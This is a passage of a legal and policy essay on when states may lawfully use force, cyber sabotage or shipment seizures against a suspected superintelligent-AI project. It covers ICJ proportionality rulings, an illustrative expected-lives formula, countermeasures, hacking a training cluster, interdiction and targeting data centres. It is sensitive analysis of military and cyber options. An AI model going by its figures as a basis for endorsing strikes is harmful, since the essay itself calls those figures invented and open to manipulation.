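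The International Court of Justice has mostly judged proportionality by comparing the scale of the response with the scale of what provoked it. In the Nicaragua case, the judges did not know exactly how much aid Nicaragua had sent to the rebels in El Salvador, but they found that the American mining of Nicaraguan ports and attacks on ports and oil installations "could not have been proportionate to that aid". They also objected that the United States had kept using force long after any armed attack by Nicaragua could have been under way, which is closer to a means-end argument.

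The International Court of Justice (2003) made a similar comparison in the oil platforms case. In April 1988 a mine badly damaged an American warship and injured ten sailors, but the ship stayed afloat and nobody died. Four days later the United States attacked two Iranian oil complexes and destroyed two frigates and several other naval vessels and aircraft. The Court said it could not "close its eyes to the scale of the whole operation" and found both the operation and the attack on the platforms disproportionate. It said a smaller American attack in October 1987, after a missile hit a tanker, might have been proportionate if it had been necessary.

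These rulings support tit for tat less strongly than they appear to. In both cases the Court had already rejected self-defence on other grounds, so its remarks on proportionality did not decide the outcome. One academic critique, *The Oil Platforms Case*, concludes that the Court dealt inadequately with the law of self-defence. The judges also did not have to consider a case in which only a large response could stop a small but continuing attack, where the two tests conflict most clearly.

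In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice did not accept that proportionality rules out nuclear weapons in every case. Some states had argued that a nuclear response could never be proportionate, because it would probably escalate. The Court declined to quantify that risk, but said states must bear it in mind and also consider damage to the environment. A government planning to strike a nuclear-armed state's data centre therefore has to consider escalation, although the Court gave no method for doing so.

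### When the harm is extinction

Tit for tat gives no usable limit on force against an ASI project. Before the system exists, there is no attack to match. If the side using force instead matched its response to the harm it feared, almost any response short of killing everyone would be proportionate, including nuclear war.

The means-end test works better, because the force needed to disable a building does not depend on how many people the project inside endangers. A state that can stop a project by destroying its chips has no reason to also destroy the nearby port. The draft by Scher and colleagues seems to adopt this test, since it permits actions that are "necessary and proportionate to prevent such activities".

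However, the means-end test does not show when even the smallest effective amount of force is too much. If only an invasion would stop a project, a government still has to decide whether stopping it is worth an invasion. One way to approach the question is to estimate the expected lives saved, which means the number of lives at stake multiplied by the chance that the strike saves them:

expected lives saved = p × s × (1 − r) × N

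- p is the chance that the project would end in catastrophe if left alone;
- s is the chance that the strike stops it;
- r is the chance that someone else then causes the catastrophe anyway;
- N is the number of lives at stake.

These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. If p = 0.1, s = 0.5, r = 0.9 and N = 8 billion, roughly everyone alive, the result is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 8 billion, or 40 million expected lives saved. The strike prevents extinction in only one case in 200, but the expected total is still large because so many lives are at stake.

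Now suppose that the strike might start a war that kills 1 billion people. If the chance of that is 2%, the expected death toll from the war is 20 million, and the strike saves 20 million lives on balance. If the chance is 5%, the expected death toll is 50 million, and the strike does more harm than good. The break-even point is 4%. The answer therefore depends on telling a 2% risk of nuclear war from a 5% risk, which no intelligence service can reliably do.

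The other inputs matter just as much. Each row of the next table changes one of the invented numbers and keeps the rest.

| Change | Expected lives saved | Chance of war at which the strike breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 million | 4% |
| The project would almost certainly be fatal (p = 0.9) | 360 million | 36% |
| The project is probably harmless (p = 0.01) | 4 million | 0.4% |
| Copies of the model would probably survive (s = 0.1) | 8 million | 0.8% |
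| A treaty restrains many other developers (r = 0.5) | 200 million | 20% |

Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. That figure covers all future AI development, and the danger from one suspected project could be much smaller. For MIRI's researchers, who expect ASI built with present methods to be disastrous, p depends mainly on whether the suspected project would produce ASI.

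The value of r depends on what everyone else is doing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped its AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Destroying the leading project in an open race would likewise gain little time. If most countries were obeying a treaty, destroying the one project that broke it would achieve much more. The calculation therefore gives much stronger support to protective actions that enforce a working agreement than to those that substitute for one.

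The risk of war depends mostly on the target. A raid on a small country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally is very unlikely to start a war that kills a billion people, whereas a raid on China or the United States might. A government that relied on the calculation would be most willing to bomb weak countries, even though the most advanced projects are in the strongest ones.

The formula also counts a strike as saving nobody if another developer causes the catastrophe five years later, although everyone has gained five years of life. It omits any medicines or wealth that a harmless project would have produced and, most importantly, future generations. If N included a trillion people not yet born, the same strike would save about 5 billion expected lives. It would then seem worthwhile even if it were certain to start a war that killed a billion people, provided that the survivors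 could rebuild. With stakes this large, the calculation can justify almost any use of force.

### Limits on the calculation

An estimate of 10% can come from an inspector's report or from a guess, and the formula gives the same result in both cases. A treaty could correct this with an evidence threshold, under which a government could not count a danger until it had specific evidence about the project, such as records of the training run or testimony from staff.

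Experience with low thresholds is discouraging. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported that Dick Cheney, the American vice-president, wanted the government to respond as if it were certain that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, even if the chance was only 1%. Such a rule leaves little reason to check whether the danger is real.

The International Court of Justice has been much stricter. In the oil platforms case, the United States asked for some discretion because it had judged in good faith that the attacks were necessary. The court replied that the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for discretion. A government that sincerely believed its own estimate of p could expect the same answer.

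An evidence threshold cannot require that the catastrophe has already happened, because nobody would survive it. It can require evidence of facts that make a catastrophe more likely, such as the scale of the training run, the system's abilities in tests and the developer's safeguards. Governments would still disagree about how dangerous those facts were, but they would be discussing a real project.

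A second problem is that very small probabilities can justify killing when the stakes are large enough. If a project had a one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic, with the other invented numbers unchanged, the strike would still save an expected 400 lives. A raid that killed fifty technicians would then seem proportionate, unless it also carried a risk of war. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book that the MIRI draft accompanies, named this kind of problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In his example, a stranger demands money and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people unless he gets it. Someone who only multiplies the stakes by the probability might have to pay, however absurd the threat.

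Some philosophers would therefore ignore probabilities below a cutoff. MIRI can reply that 10% is far above any reasonable cutoff. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry and many other industries take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. This is a good argument for regulating AI, and perhaps for banning ASI. But a decision to bomb concerns one cluster of chips at a time, and the argument does not show that every suspicious cluster carries a 10% risk.

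A cutoff is also easy to evade. Suppose a government ignores risks below 1% and plans a hundred raids, each with a 0.1% chance of starting a major war. It could ignore the risk of each raid, yet the chance that at least one starts a war is almost 10%. The government should estimate the risk of the whole campaign, much as the Court looked at the whole American operation of 1988.

The deepest objection is that people have rights which a government may not override simply to save a greater number of people. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The judges held that the state could not treat innocent passengers as mere objects to be sacrificed for others, even if the passengers would probably die anyway. On this view, a government may not knowingly kill cleaners and night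 guards at a data centre, or expose millions of uninvolved people to nuclear war, just because it expects to save more lives elsewhere.

An absolute ban on killing innocent people is hard to accept when the alternative is extinction. It would forbid a raid that killed one innocent guard even if the raid were certain to save everyone else. Many people who believe in rights therefore allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe. But an exception for near-certain rescues does not cover a strike that would almost certainly kill the guard and has only a 1-in-200 chance of preventing extinction. Whether people working on the project have lost some protection by helping to create the danger is a separate moral question.

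Taking rights seriously also affects how a government attacks. In April 1988 American forces warned the crews of the Iranian platforms before opening fire, and many of the workers left. A similar warning at a data centre could save most of the staff and still let the attacker destroy the chips. But the warning would also give the developer time to copy the model elsewhere, so the attacker would have to accept a lower chance of success in return for fewer deaths.

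Given these objections, a government should use the calculation to rule strikes out rather than to approve them. If a strike would probably cause more deaths than it prevented, even on assumptions favourable to the attacker, it is hard to call it proportionate under any test. If the calculation shows a net saving of lives, the government still needs good evidence, a lawful basis and a justification it can give to the people it would put at risk. It should also have others check its figures, because a government that wants to attack can get the result it wants by changing r or the risk of war by a few percentage points.

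### Regime change and occupation

The means-end test can lead an attacker towards larger and larger operations. A country whose chips have been destroyed can buy more, so the surest way to stop its project may be to remove its government. Suppose that, in the invented example, an invasion raised the chance of stopping the project from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected lives saved would rise from 40 million to 72 million. Even if the invasion killed a million people, it would still save more lives in expectation, so long as the risk of a wider war did not rise much.

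Article XII's bans on regime change and permanent occupation restrict this kind of expansion, however many lives the attacker believes are at stake.

Existing law already covers part of the same ground as Article XII. According to Graham's manual, force with an aim unrelated to self-defence is not self-defence. In the Nicaragua case, *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice held that a state intervenes unlawfully if, to coerce a government, it supports rebels who want to overthrow that government, even if the state's own aims are narrower. The Court also rejected American complaints about a "totalitarian Communist dictatorship", holding that a country's choice of political system gives no other state a right to intervene. Article XII adds a written commitment that the council can check and the target can rely on when deciding how to respond.

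The 2026 war against Iran shows why a clear aim matters. By the end of March, a month into the war, nearly 2,000 people had died across the region. D'Alessandra groups the American government's explanations for the war into protecting protesters, regime change and self-defence. With several aims, nobody could say how much force was enough, because bringing down the government would take far more force than disabling centrifuges.

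The ban on regime change covers only protective actions used as a "pretext", so it would not apply to a state that openly and sincerely believed only a new government could prevent ASI. Such a state could even argue that regime change was within the permitted aim. The article also does not mention temporary occupation, which could last for years. A stronger clause would forbid removing a government by force, whatever the motive. It would also limit any occupation to a short, fixed period for removing chips, and allow only the council to extend it.

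A strict ban would make some protective actions less effective, because a hostile government that survived an attack could rebuild, and members would have to rely on export controls, inspections or further strikes to stop it. But leaders who expect to be overthrown have little reason to hand over their chips and a strong reason to fight as hard as they can. If a credible promise to leave them in power reduced the chance of a major war from 5% to 2%, the strike in the original example would save 20 million expected lives on balance instead of losing 10 million. The leaders would probably judge whether the promise was credible by what the attacker had done elsewhere.

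## May states sabotage computers or seize shipments instead?

Article XII of the MIRI draft lists cyber sabotage and chip seizures alongside military attacks and sets the same conditions for all three. International law treats them differently. Sabotage or seizure that stops short of force may be lawful even if the Security Council has not authorized it and no armed attack has occurred, provided that it responds to another state's breach of international law or that the government whose consent is needed has given it.

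### Answering a breach

In May 1978 French police stopped passengers from leaving a Pan Am plane in Paris. The airline had moved them to a smaller aircraft in London, which France thought its aviation agreement with the United States did not allow. The United States responded by moving to suspend some Air France flights to Los Angeles, which would normally have broken the agreement too. An arbitral tribunal accepted the American response as a countermeasure.

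The International Law Commission (2001) set out the conditions for countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility:

- the target state has already broken an obligation to the state that responds;
- the responding state has demanded compliance and offers to negotiate;
- the response aims to bring the target back into compliance, not to punish it;
- it is temporary and, as far as possible, reversible;
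- it is proportionate;
- it involves no force and does not breach certain basic obligations, such as those under peremptory norms.

A state's response to a breach must be proportionate. In the dispute over the Danube dams, Hungary broke the treaty first, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The International Court of Justice ruled that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

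A state that takes countermeasures also does so at its own risk. If it disables a cluster it honestly believes is training a forbidden model, and the cluster was actually forecasting the weather, that belief does not excuse the act. Article XII is more lenient because it requires only "credible evidence".

The duty to demand compliance makes sabotage harder, because a developer who expects sabotage can prepare for it. In an emergency, the Commission's articles let a state skip the notice and the offer to negotiate. Britain's attorney-general went further in 2018, saying that a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion does not always have to give notice.

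Countermeasures may target only the state responsible for the breach. This matters for AI because developers often rent chips abroad. If a company from one country secretly trains a forbidden model in a data centre in another, sabotaging the data centre infringes the rights of the host country. The state responsible for the sabotage must therefore identify a breach by the host country, such as a failure to monitor the site as the treaty requires. This rule does not protect customers who lose business as a side effect, unless the state responsible for the sabotage owed their governments a separate obligation.

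### Why a non-member is harder to reach

A treaty member that hosts a forbidden training run breaks its promise to the other members, so they may respond with countermeasures. They have no grounds for countermeasures against a state that never joined the treaty and trains a large model on its own territory, because that state has broken no promise to them.

Members can still respond to a non-member with retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that break no legal obligation. They can refuse to sell it chips, deny visas to its researchers or withdraw voluntary aid. Hacking into its data centres may not qualify, because most governments consider some kinds of hacking unlawful unless the state responsible has a legal excuse.

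A non-member may be breaching some other rule, such as a Security Council order to stop or the general duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. A breach of the duty to prevent harm would be hard to prove, because the duty requires only reasonable care, and a host government that regulated its developers could claim to have taken it.

A former member's legal position is between that of a member and that of a state that never joined. The MIRI draft treaty requires a member to give up its large chip clusters before it leaves. A state that leaves without doing so remains responsible for that breach, because leaving a treaty does not cancel responsibility for earlier violations.

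An AI treaty could make the law clearer by listing the kinds of disruption that members accept in advance and how much warning each needs. The International Law Commission's rules let a treaty replace the general rules on countermeasures with its own. World Trade Organization members, for example, must get authorisation before they retaliate. Consent to measures short of force would also avoid the conflict with the UN Charter that air strikes raise.

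### Who counts as injured?

A small country may lack the skill to disrupt a data centre and want an ally to do it. The ally's right to do so is disputed. In 2001 the Commission called countermeasures by states that were not injured "controversial" and left the question open.

Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, reopened the question in 2019 by arguing that states not directly injured by a cyber operation may take countermeasures to help the victim. France rejected the idea a few months later. According to Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, eleven states had taken a position by February 2025, but only six clearly supported some version of the right: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. *Collective Cyber Countermeasures?* (Schmitt and Watts, 2021) quotes a statement by New Zealand that it was "open to the proposition"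 in limited circumstances. Canada sees too little state practice to support the right.

Delerue thinks part of the disagreement comes from confusing two different rights. Some governments mean a right to act because the victim asks for help. Others mean a right to act because the violator has broken an obligation that protects everyone, such as the ban on genocide. A state could accept one of these rights and reject the other.

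*Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024) finds that current law gives uninjured states no right to take countermeasures on a victim's behalf, though they may help the victim take its own if the help is otherwise lawful. An ally could therefore supply expertise while the injured state ran the operation. *Police Your Own* (Strasberg and Gherezghiher, 2025) objects that if allies may step in only for collective self-defence, a victim has an incentive to exaggerate an incident into an armed attack. Members of an AI treaty would have the same incentive if Article XII's appeal to self-defence were their only basis for acting together.

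They may not need to settle the dispute, however. Under the Commission's articles, if each party's restraint under a treaty depends on everyone else's, a breach injures every party. The commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example, and a ban on ASI fits well because one violator could endanger all the others. Every member could then respond in its own name to a forbidden run in any other member state. The harder problem would be that if thirty members each took a modest countermeasure, the total might be excessive, so the treaty body would need to coordinate them.

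### When hacking counts as force

Countermeasures cannot involve force, so the legality of sabotage depends on what counts as force. The best-known test comes from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding set of 154 rules written by legal experts convened by the CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. Under Rule 69, which CCDCOE's *Scenario 17* quotes, a cyber operation is a use of force when its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Using a computer to open a dam and flood a valley is therefore a use of force, just as blowing up the dam would be.

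American policy is similar. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that cyber activities causing death, injury or "significant destruction" would probably count as force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024).

Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation that causes no physical damage can count as a use of force. The UN Charter's drafters rejected a Brazilian proposal to ban economic coercion along with force, and Article 41 lists the interruption of communications among measures that do not involve armed force, which both suggest a narrow definition. But Melzer (2011), in *Cyberwarfare and International Law*, argues that the Charter could not keep the peace if states were free to black out each other's major cities as long as they left the equipment intact. France, the Netherlands and Norway all accept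 that an operation without physical effects might be a use of force if it were serious enough. As of 2022, no victim of such an operation had called it a use of force.

### Stuxnet

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* gives eight factors for judging whether an operation is comparable to conventional force. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, meets the most important of them.

| Factor | Stuxnet |
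|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | Physical damage, but no known casualties |
| Immediacy | Low, since the damage built up over months |
| Directness | High, since the code itself made the machines fail |
| Invasiveness | High, since Iran kept the plant's control systems off the internet |
| Measurability | Fair, since inspectors could count the machines Iran removed |
| Military character | Unclear |
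| State involvement | Probably high, but no government has formally accepted responsibility |
| Presumption that such acts are legal | None, since states may not normally wreck each other's machinery |

The first *Tallinn Manual* (2013) classes Stuxnet as a use of force, but its experts disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right to defend itself. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. If American agencies helped make Stuxnet, as press reports say, their government's own doctrine would have allowed Iran to respond with necessary and proportionate force.

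Stuxnet could not have been a lawful countermeasure, although Iran was in breach at the time for refusing the Security Council's 2006 order to suspend enrichment. A state may not answer even a clear breach with force, and destroying a centrifuge is irreversible. To act lawfully, Stuxnet's makers would have needed a valid claim of self-defence or the Council's authorisation. Stuxnet is much easier to defend morally than an air strike because it killed no one, but it was still a use of force in law.

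### Hacking short of force

An operation that does not amount to force may still violate the target's sovereignty. Most governments that have published a position treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break. Britain regards it as a principle behind other rules, such as the ban on intervention, and not as a rule that can be broken on its own.

Governments that accept the rule disagree about what breaks it. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an operation breaks the rule if it causes physical damage or a loss of functionality, or interferes with work that only a government can do, such as running the courts. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands endorse this approach, but France objects to any unauthorised penetration of its systems by another state.

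An operation violates the ban on intervention only if it coerces a state over a matter the state is free to decide for itself. The ban therefore protects non-members more than members. A non-member is free to choose its own AI policy, so sabotage meant to force it to give up large training runs could be unlawful intervention. A member has already agreed to limit its training runs, so it can hardly claim to be free to exceed the limit.

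### Three operations on a training cluster

Suppose a treaty member hosts a secret cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, worth about $300 million at 2025 prices, and another member can reach it by computer. The table lists three things the other member might do, with a grade for each.

| Operation | Does it violate sovereignty? | Is it force? | Could it be a countermeasure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the cluster's logs | Yes for France; probably not under the Tallinn test | No | Yes, if it needs an excuse |
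| Corrupting the training run | Yes for France; disputed under the Tallinn test if the chips still work | Probably not | Yes, if the host is in breach |
| Destroying the chips | Yes | Almost certainly | No |

Reading the logs is espionage, which international law does not generally forbid in peacetime, though it breaks the host country's own law. Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues partly protects it. Members promise not to interfere with one another's "national technical means", an arms-control term for satellites, signals collection and other remote monitoring. But they must also use these means consistently with international law, so the article does not clearly permit hacking. A clause explicitly allowing members to hack in to read logs would be useful, because the logs could show whether a run is illegal before anyone considers stopping it.

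Corrupting the training run might destroy weeks of work worth millions of dollars, but it would not damage the machines, and causing economic loss does not normally count as force. The operation is also fairly easy to reverse if the developer can return to an earlier saved copy of the model.

The secrecy of sabotage is a bigger legal problem than its severity. A countermeasure must aim to make the host state comply, so that state would need to know why the training run had failed and what would end the interference. Secretly corrupting a model could also be dangerous, because the developer might finish and use it without knowing that someone had altered it. Openly interrupting the run and publicly demanding an inspection would be safer and much easier to justify.

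Destroying the chips is a use of force, whether by missile or by cyberattack. Melzer argues that the UN Charter forbids even minor force, while other lawyers would exempt very small amounts of damage. Such an exemption might cover wrecking one server but would not cover a $300 million cluster, so a state that destroyed the cluster would need the same legal basis as for an air strike.

These grades also depend on what else the cluster is used for. If the same machines controlled a city's power supply, interrupting them could put lives at risk and so count as force, even if every chip stayed intact.

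### Boarding a ship

A state may prefer interdiction, which means stopping, searching or seizing a shipment of hardware on its way to a prohibited programme. Its legality depends mainly on where the shipment is.

On the high seas, a merchant ship is normally subject only to its flag state, the country that registered it. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a foreign warship board a merchant ship without the flag state's consent in a few cases, such as when that ship is suspected of piracy, slave trading or having no nationality. Carrying weapons materials or chips is not one of these cases. Warships and other government ships on non-commercial service are immune even then. A state has much more power over a merchant ship in its port, where the ship is subject to local law.

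A flag state can consent to a boarding. The United States has agreements with several of the largest ship registries that speed up consent. Under its 2004 agreement with Liberia, American officers may board a suspect ship if Liberia has not replied to a request within two hours. A 2005 protocol to the main treaty on crimes at sea covers illicit shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and lets members consent in advance to boardings if they have not replied within four hours. These clauses work because the consent is narrow, and a government gives up far less by allowing a search of a commercial ship than by consenting to air strikes.

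The legal case for seizing shipments without consent is weak. If a treaty member smuggled chips on ships flying its own flag, another member might defend a peaceful boarding as a countermeasure. But fighting a crew that resisted would probably break the rule that countermeasures must not involve force. A wider blockade would need Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence. The United States faced this difficulty when it quarantined Cuba in 1962.

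### The *So San* and the *BBC China*

In December 2002 a Spanish frigate stopped the *So San*, a freighter from North Korea, in the Arabian Sea. The freighter was flying no flag, so the Spanish navy could treat it as a ship without nationality and board it. The boarding party found 15 Scud missiles, bound for Yemen, under sacks of cement.

Yemen protested that it had bought the missiles from North Korea for its own defence. The United States, which had taken charge of the ship, released it within days. The White House said international law did not prohibit the purchase. A navy could lawfully search the ship without having the right to keep its cargo.

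The following May, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which governments promise to help stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and the materials for making them. More than 100 have endorsed it, though China has not. Members agree to use the powers they already have, such as searching ships in their own ports, and to seriously consider any request to board a ship flying their flag. The initiative is not a treaty and creates no new power to board ships.

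The *BBC China* was an easier case. In October 2003 American and British intelligence learned that this German-owned ship was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya for its secret nuclear programme. At the German government's request, the owner diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the parts, so nobody had to storm the ship at sea. Libya had also promised in the NPT not to build nuclear weapons, so it could not claim, as Yemen had, that the purchase was lawful.

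Two months later Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American officials credited the seizure, but Libya had wanted relief from sanctions for years and had approached Britain about its weapons in March 2003, seven months before the ship reached Taranto. The seizure probably strengthened the American and British position by showing Libya how much the two governments knew, though it is unlikely to have produced the decision alone.

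Libya then let inspectors in, and aircraft flew much of its nuclear equipment to the United States. The programme ended without an attack, and Libya got sanctions lifted and diplomatic relations restored. The bargain looked worse to other governments after 2011, when rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea said that Libya's mistake had been to disarm.

### North Korean cargo

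Against North Korea, the Security Council gradually replaced voluntary cooperation with binding duties. Each of these resolutions went a little further.

| Resolution | What it added |
|---|---|
| 1718 (2006) | Called on states to cooperate in inspecting North Korean cargo |
| 1874 (2009) | Required a flag state that refuses a boarding at sea to send the ship to port for inspection |
| 2094 (2013) | Required states to inspect suspicious cargo on their territory |
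| 2270 (2016) | Required states to inspect all such cargo on their territory, suspicious or not |
| 2375 (2017) | Threatened penalties against a ship if its flag state allows neither kind of inspection |
| 2397 (2017) | Required states to seize a ship in their ports if they have reasonable grounds to think it broke the sanctions |

None of them allows a navy to board a ship on the high seas without the flag state's consent. An American draft in September 2017 would have allowed force against ships on a UN list, but the Council dropped that provision before voting.

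An attempt to inspect a ship can stop a delivery even if nobody boards. In 2011 an American destroyer followed the *Light*, which the United States suspected of carrying missile parts from North Korea to Myanmar. The *Light* sailed under the flag of Belize, which agreed to an inspection. The crew refused, but the ship turned round and took its cargo back to North Korea.

These rules did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and it has evaded them by moving goods between ships at sea. The rules also depend on the great powers' continued support. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions, although it had voted for all six resolutions.

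### What carries over to AI chips

Chips are harder to intercept than missiles. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so about 2,000 chips, enough to exceed the draft treaty's training limit in six days, would weigh about 33 tonnes before packaging. One large cargo plane could carry them, or smugglers could split them among many small consignments.

Navies cannot board aircraft in flight, and the Chicago Convention on civil aviation bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in the air. But every state controls its own airspace and airports, so it can refuse planes permission to cross its territory and search those that land. In December 2009, Thai police found about 35 tonnes of North Korean weapons on a cargo plane that had stopped in Bangkok to refuel. For chips, airport inspections would matter much more than the right to board ships at sea.

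Inspectors would also find chips harder to judge than the cargo of the *BBC China*. Centrifuge parts made to a known design have few innocent uses, but a hospital, a bank and a forbidden AI project might all order the same chip, so an inspector could not tell which of them had ordered it by opening the crate. The law would have to depend on the buyer, the destination and whether the treaty body had registered the chips. If the buyer was a non-member and the carrier had broken no export rule, a member might be able to search the cargo but not keep it, as happened to the United States with the *So San*.

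The point of sale is a better place to act, because few companies make advanced chips. But export controls work only if someone can check what happens after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that American controls depend on detecting diversion through third countries and verifying how buyers use the chips, but provide no way to do either. Technology may help to fill this gap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had built software to verify where its chips are. A treaty could make such checks a condition of sale, which would avoid the need for consent to board a ship.

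Even if states intercepted every chip shipment, a developer could still build a forbidden model with chips already in the country or computing power rented abroad. Interdiction can limit how fast a project grows, but stopping one that already has its chips would take inspection, a remote shutdown or force.

A Security Council resolution modelled on the later North Korean ones would give states the firmest basis for stopping shipments. It could require every state to inspect chip shipments bound for a named country at its own ports and airports, and to hold any that the treaty body had not approved. The resolution would also bind states outside the treaty, and it would not depend on calling the shipment an attack. Russia and China accepted such rules for North Korea, but they would be less likely to accept them for a country they wanted to protect.

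Mistakes would still be harmful, particularly in an agreement led by the United States and China. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia. The inspectors found none of the chemicals, and the United States refused to apologise.

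The law of the sea already requires compensation when a warship boards an innocent ship on an unfounded suspicion. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to chips and require states to store seized hardware rather than destroy it. A wrongly accused buyer would then get its chips back, with payment for the delay.

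## Can a data centre lawfully be attacked?

A government that cannot stop a forbidden AI project by hacking it or seizing its supplies may want to bomb its data centre. Even with a lawful reason to use force, it must obey the law of armed conflict from the first strike. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt in Just Security, explains that Iran's 2026 bombardment of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain itself started an armed conflict with both countries. A raid on a data centre in a country at peace would also start an armed conflict.

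### What counts as a military objective

An attacker may aim only at military objectives. The definition comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. As customary law it also binds states that never joined the protocol, such as the United States, Israel and Iran. An object must meet two conditions:

1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an "effective contribution to military action".
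2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

An object that fails either condition is civilian, and a state may not attack it even if nobody would be hurt. A data centre could meet the first condition in four ways.

| Basis | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | The object is military in itself | Servers built into an air defence system |
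| Location | It stands on ground of military importance | A data centre inside a military base |
| Use | Armed forces use it now | A commercial site that processes intelligence for air strikes |
| Purpose | Armed forces will use it later | A site due to start running an army's targeting software next month |

Purpose is the easiest of these to abuse, because it depends on a prediction. Schmitt argues in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Just Security, 2026) that an attacker needs reliable evidence that the enemy will use the object. He discusses two warehouses of the Russian online retailer Wildberries, where Ukrainian drones killed eight workers in July 2026. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied parts for drones. They met the first condition if they regularly sent parts to the Russian army, but not if they only stocked electronics that the army might one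 day buy.

Past military use does not make a data centre a lawful target either. An Amazon data centre in Indiana helped to train Claude, an AI model that American forces reportedly used to speed up their air strikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, told The Intercept (2026) that the site's status depends on what it is doing at the time of the attack. He said it could be a target while it was fine-tuning a model for military operations, but not because it had trained one the year before.

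Under the second condition, the advantage must be military. Costing the enemy money, frightening its people or pushing its leaders to negotiate does not qualify. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is unsure whether an object is a military objective must treat it as civilian.

### One building, many customers

A commercial data centre may serve an army and a hospital at once. Most lawyers hold that once any part of a building contributes to military action, the whole building is a military objective. Schmitt, in the minority, thinks that if the attacker can hit only the part in military use, the rest stays civilian.

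Even when the building is a lawful target, the attacker must weigh the civilian harm it expects against the military advantage. Governments disagree about whether civilian harm includes damage to civilian servers inside. Suppose an army uses 10 of the 1,000 servers in a building. The United States and Israel would consider the other 990 part of the target, so their destruction would not count. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count it, and would expect the attacker to look for a way to disable only the 10, perhaps by hacking.

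Both sides agree that foreseeable deaths outside the building count, such as deaths caused by a hospital losing its patient records, and that inconvenience does not. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a service counts when it causes no physical harm. An attacker will often struggle to foresee these effects, since outsiders rarely know whose data a site holds and the operator may not know what its customers do with it. If the army keeps copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one site brings a smaller advantage, so less civilian harm is acceptable.

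The attacker must also take "all feasible precautions" to avoid harming civilians. It has to check that the target is military, choose the weapon and timing that endanger the fewest civilians, warn them if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm excessive. Bombing at night might spare most of the staff. Mint's *Decoded* points out that hitting the cooling or power equipment can disable a data centre without destroying its servers. If that equipment also supplies a town, attacking it would raise the same questions.

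Defenders must also do what is feasible to keep military work away from civilians. For instance, South Korea built a separate data centre for its defence ministry, so North Korean cyberattacks on that centre in 2017 did not affect civilian services.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE. The strikes started fires and cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires did more damage. A drone also damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, apparently by landing nearby. People in the UAE could not use banking and food-delivery apps, and service was still disrupted ten days later. In September Amazon said it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged sites, though most customers had recovered by using backups or copying data that was still accessible.

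Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had struck "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. If that was literally the reason, the attack was unlawful, because an attacker must establish a building's role before bombing it. The Intercept describes the aim as highlighting the centres' role, which would at least mean that Iran believed it knew their role before it attacked.

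No public evidence shows that any armed force was using the three sites. Klonowska and Schmitt note that the United States generally requires cloud companies to store its military data on American soil or on its bases. They think American forces would more plausibly have used Gulf sites to run AI than to store data, since distance slows data transmission, but they don't know whether this happened. The sites could have been lawful targets if American forces were using them this way. Iran attacked civilian objects if those forces were not doing so and were not almost certain to start.

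Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, go further and call the strikes likely war crimes. They argue that the attack might have been unlawful even if military use had been proven, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building. This is too strict under the prevailing view, which treats the whole building as the target. Their objection is stronger as an argument about excessive harm, particularly if the same servers run water or electricity supplies. But on the evidence made public so far, they are probably right that the attack was unlawful.

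American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centres in Tehran that week. One reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards, according to SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group. On 11 March a missile hit the data centre of Bank Sepah, a state-run bank. Moffet and Travers did not have enough information to judge the first Tehran strikes.

### Russia and Ukraine

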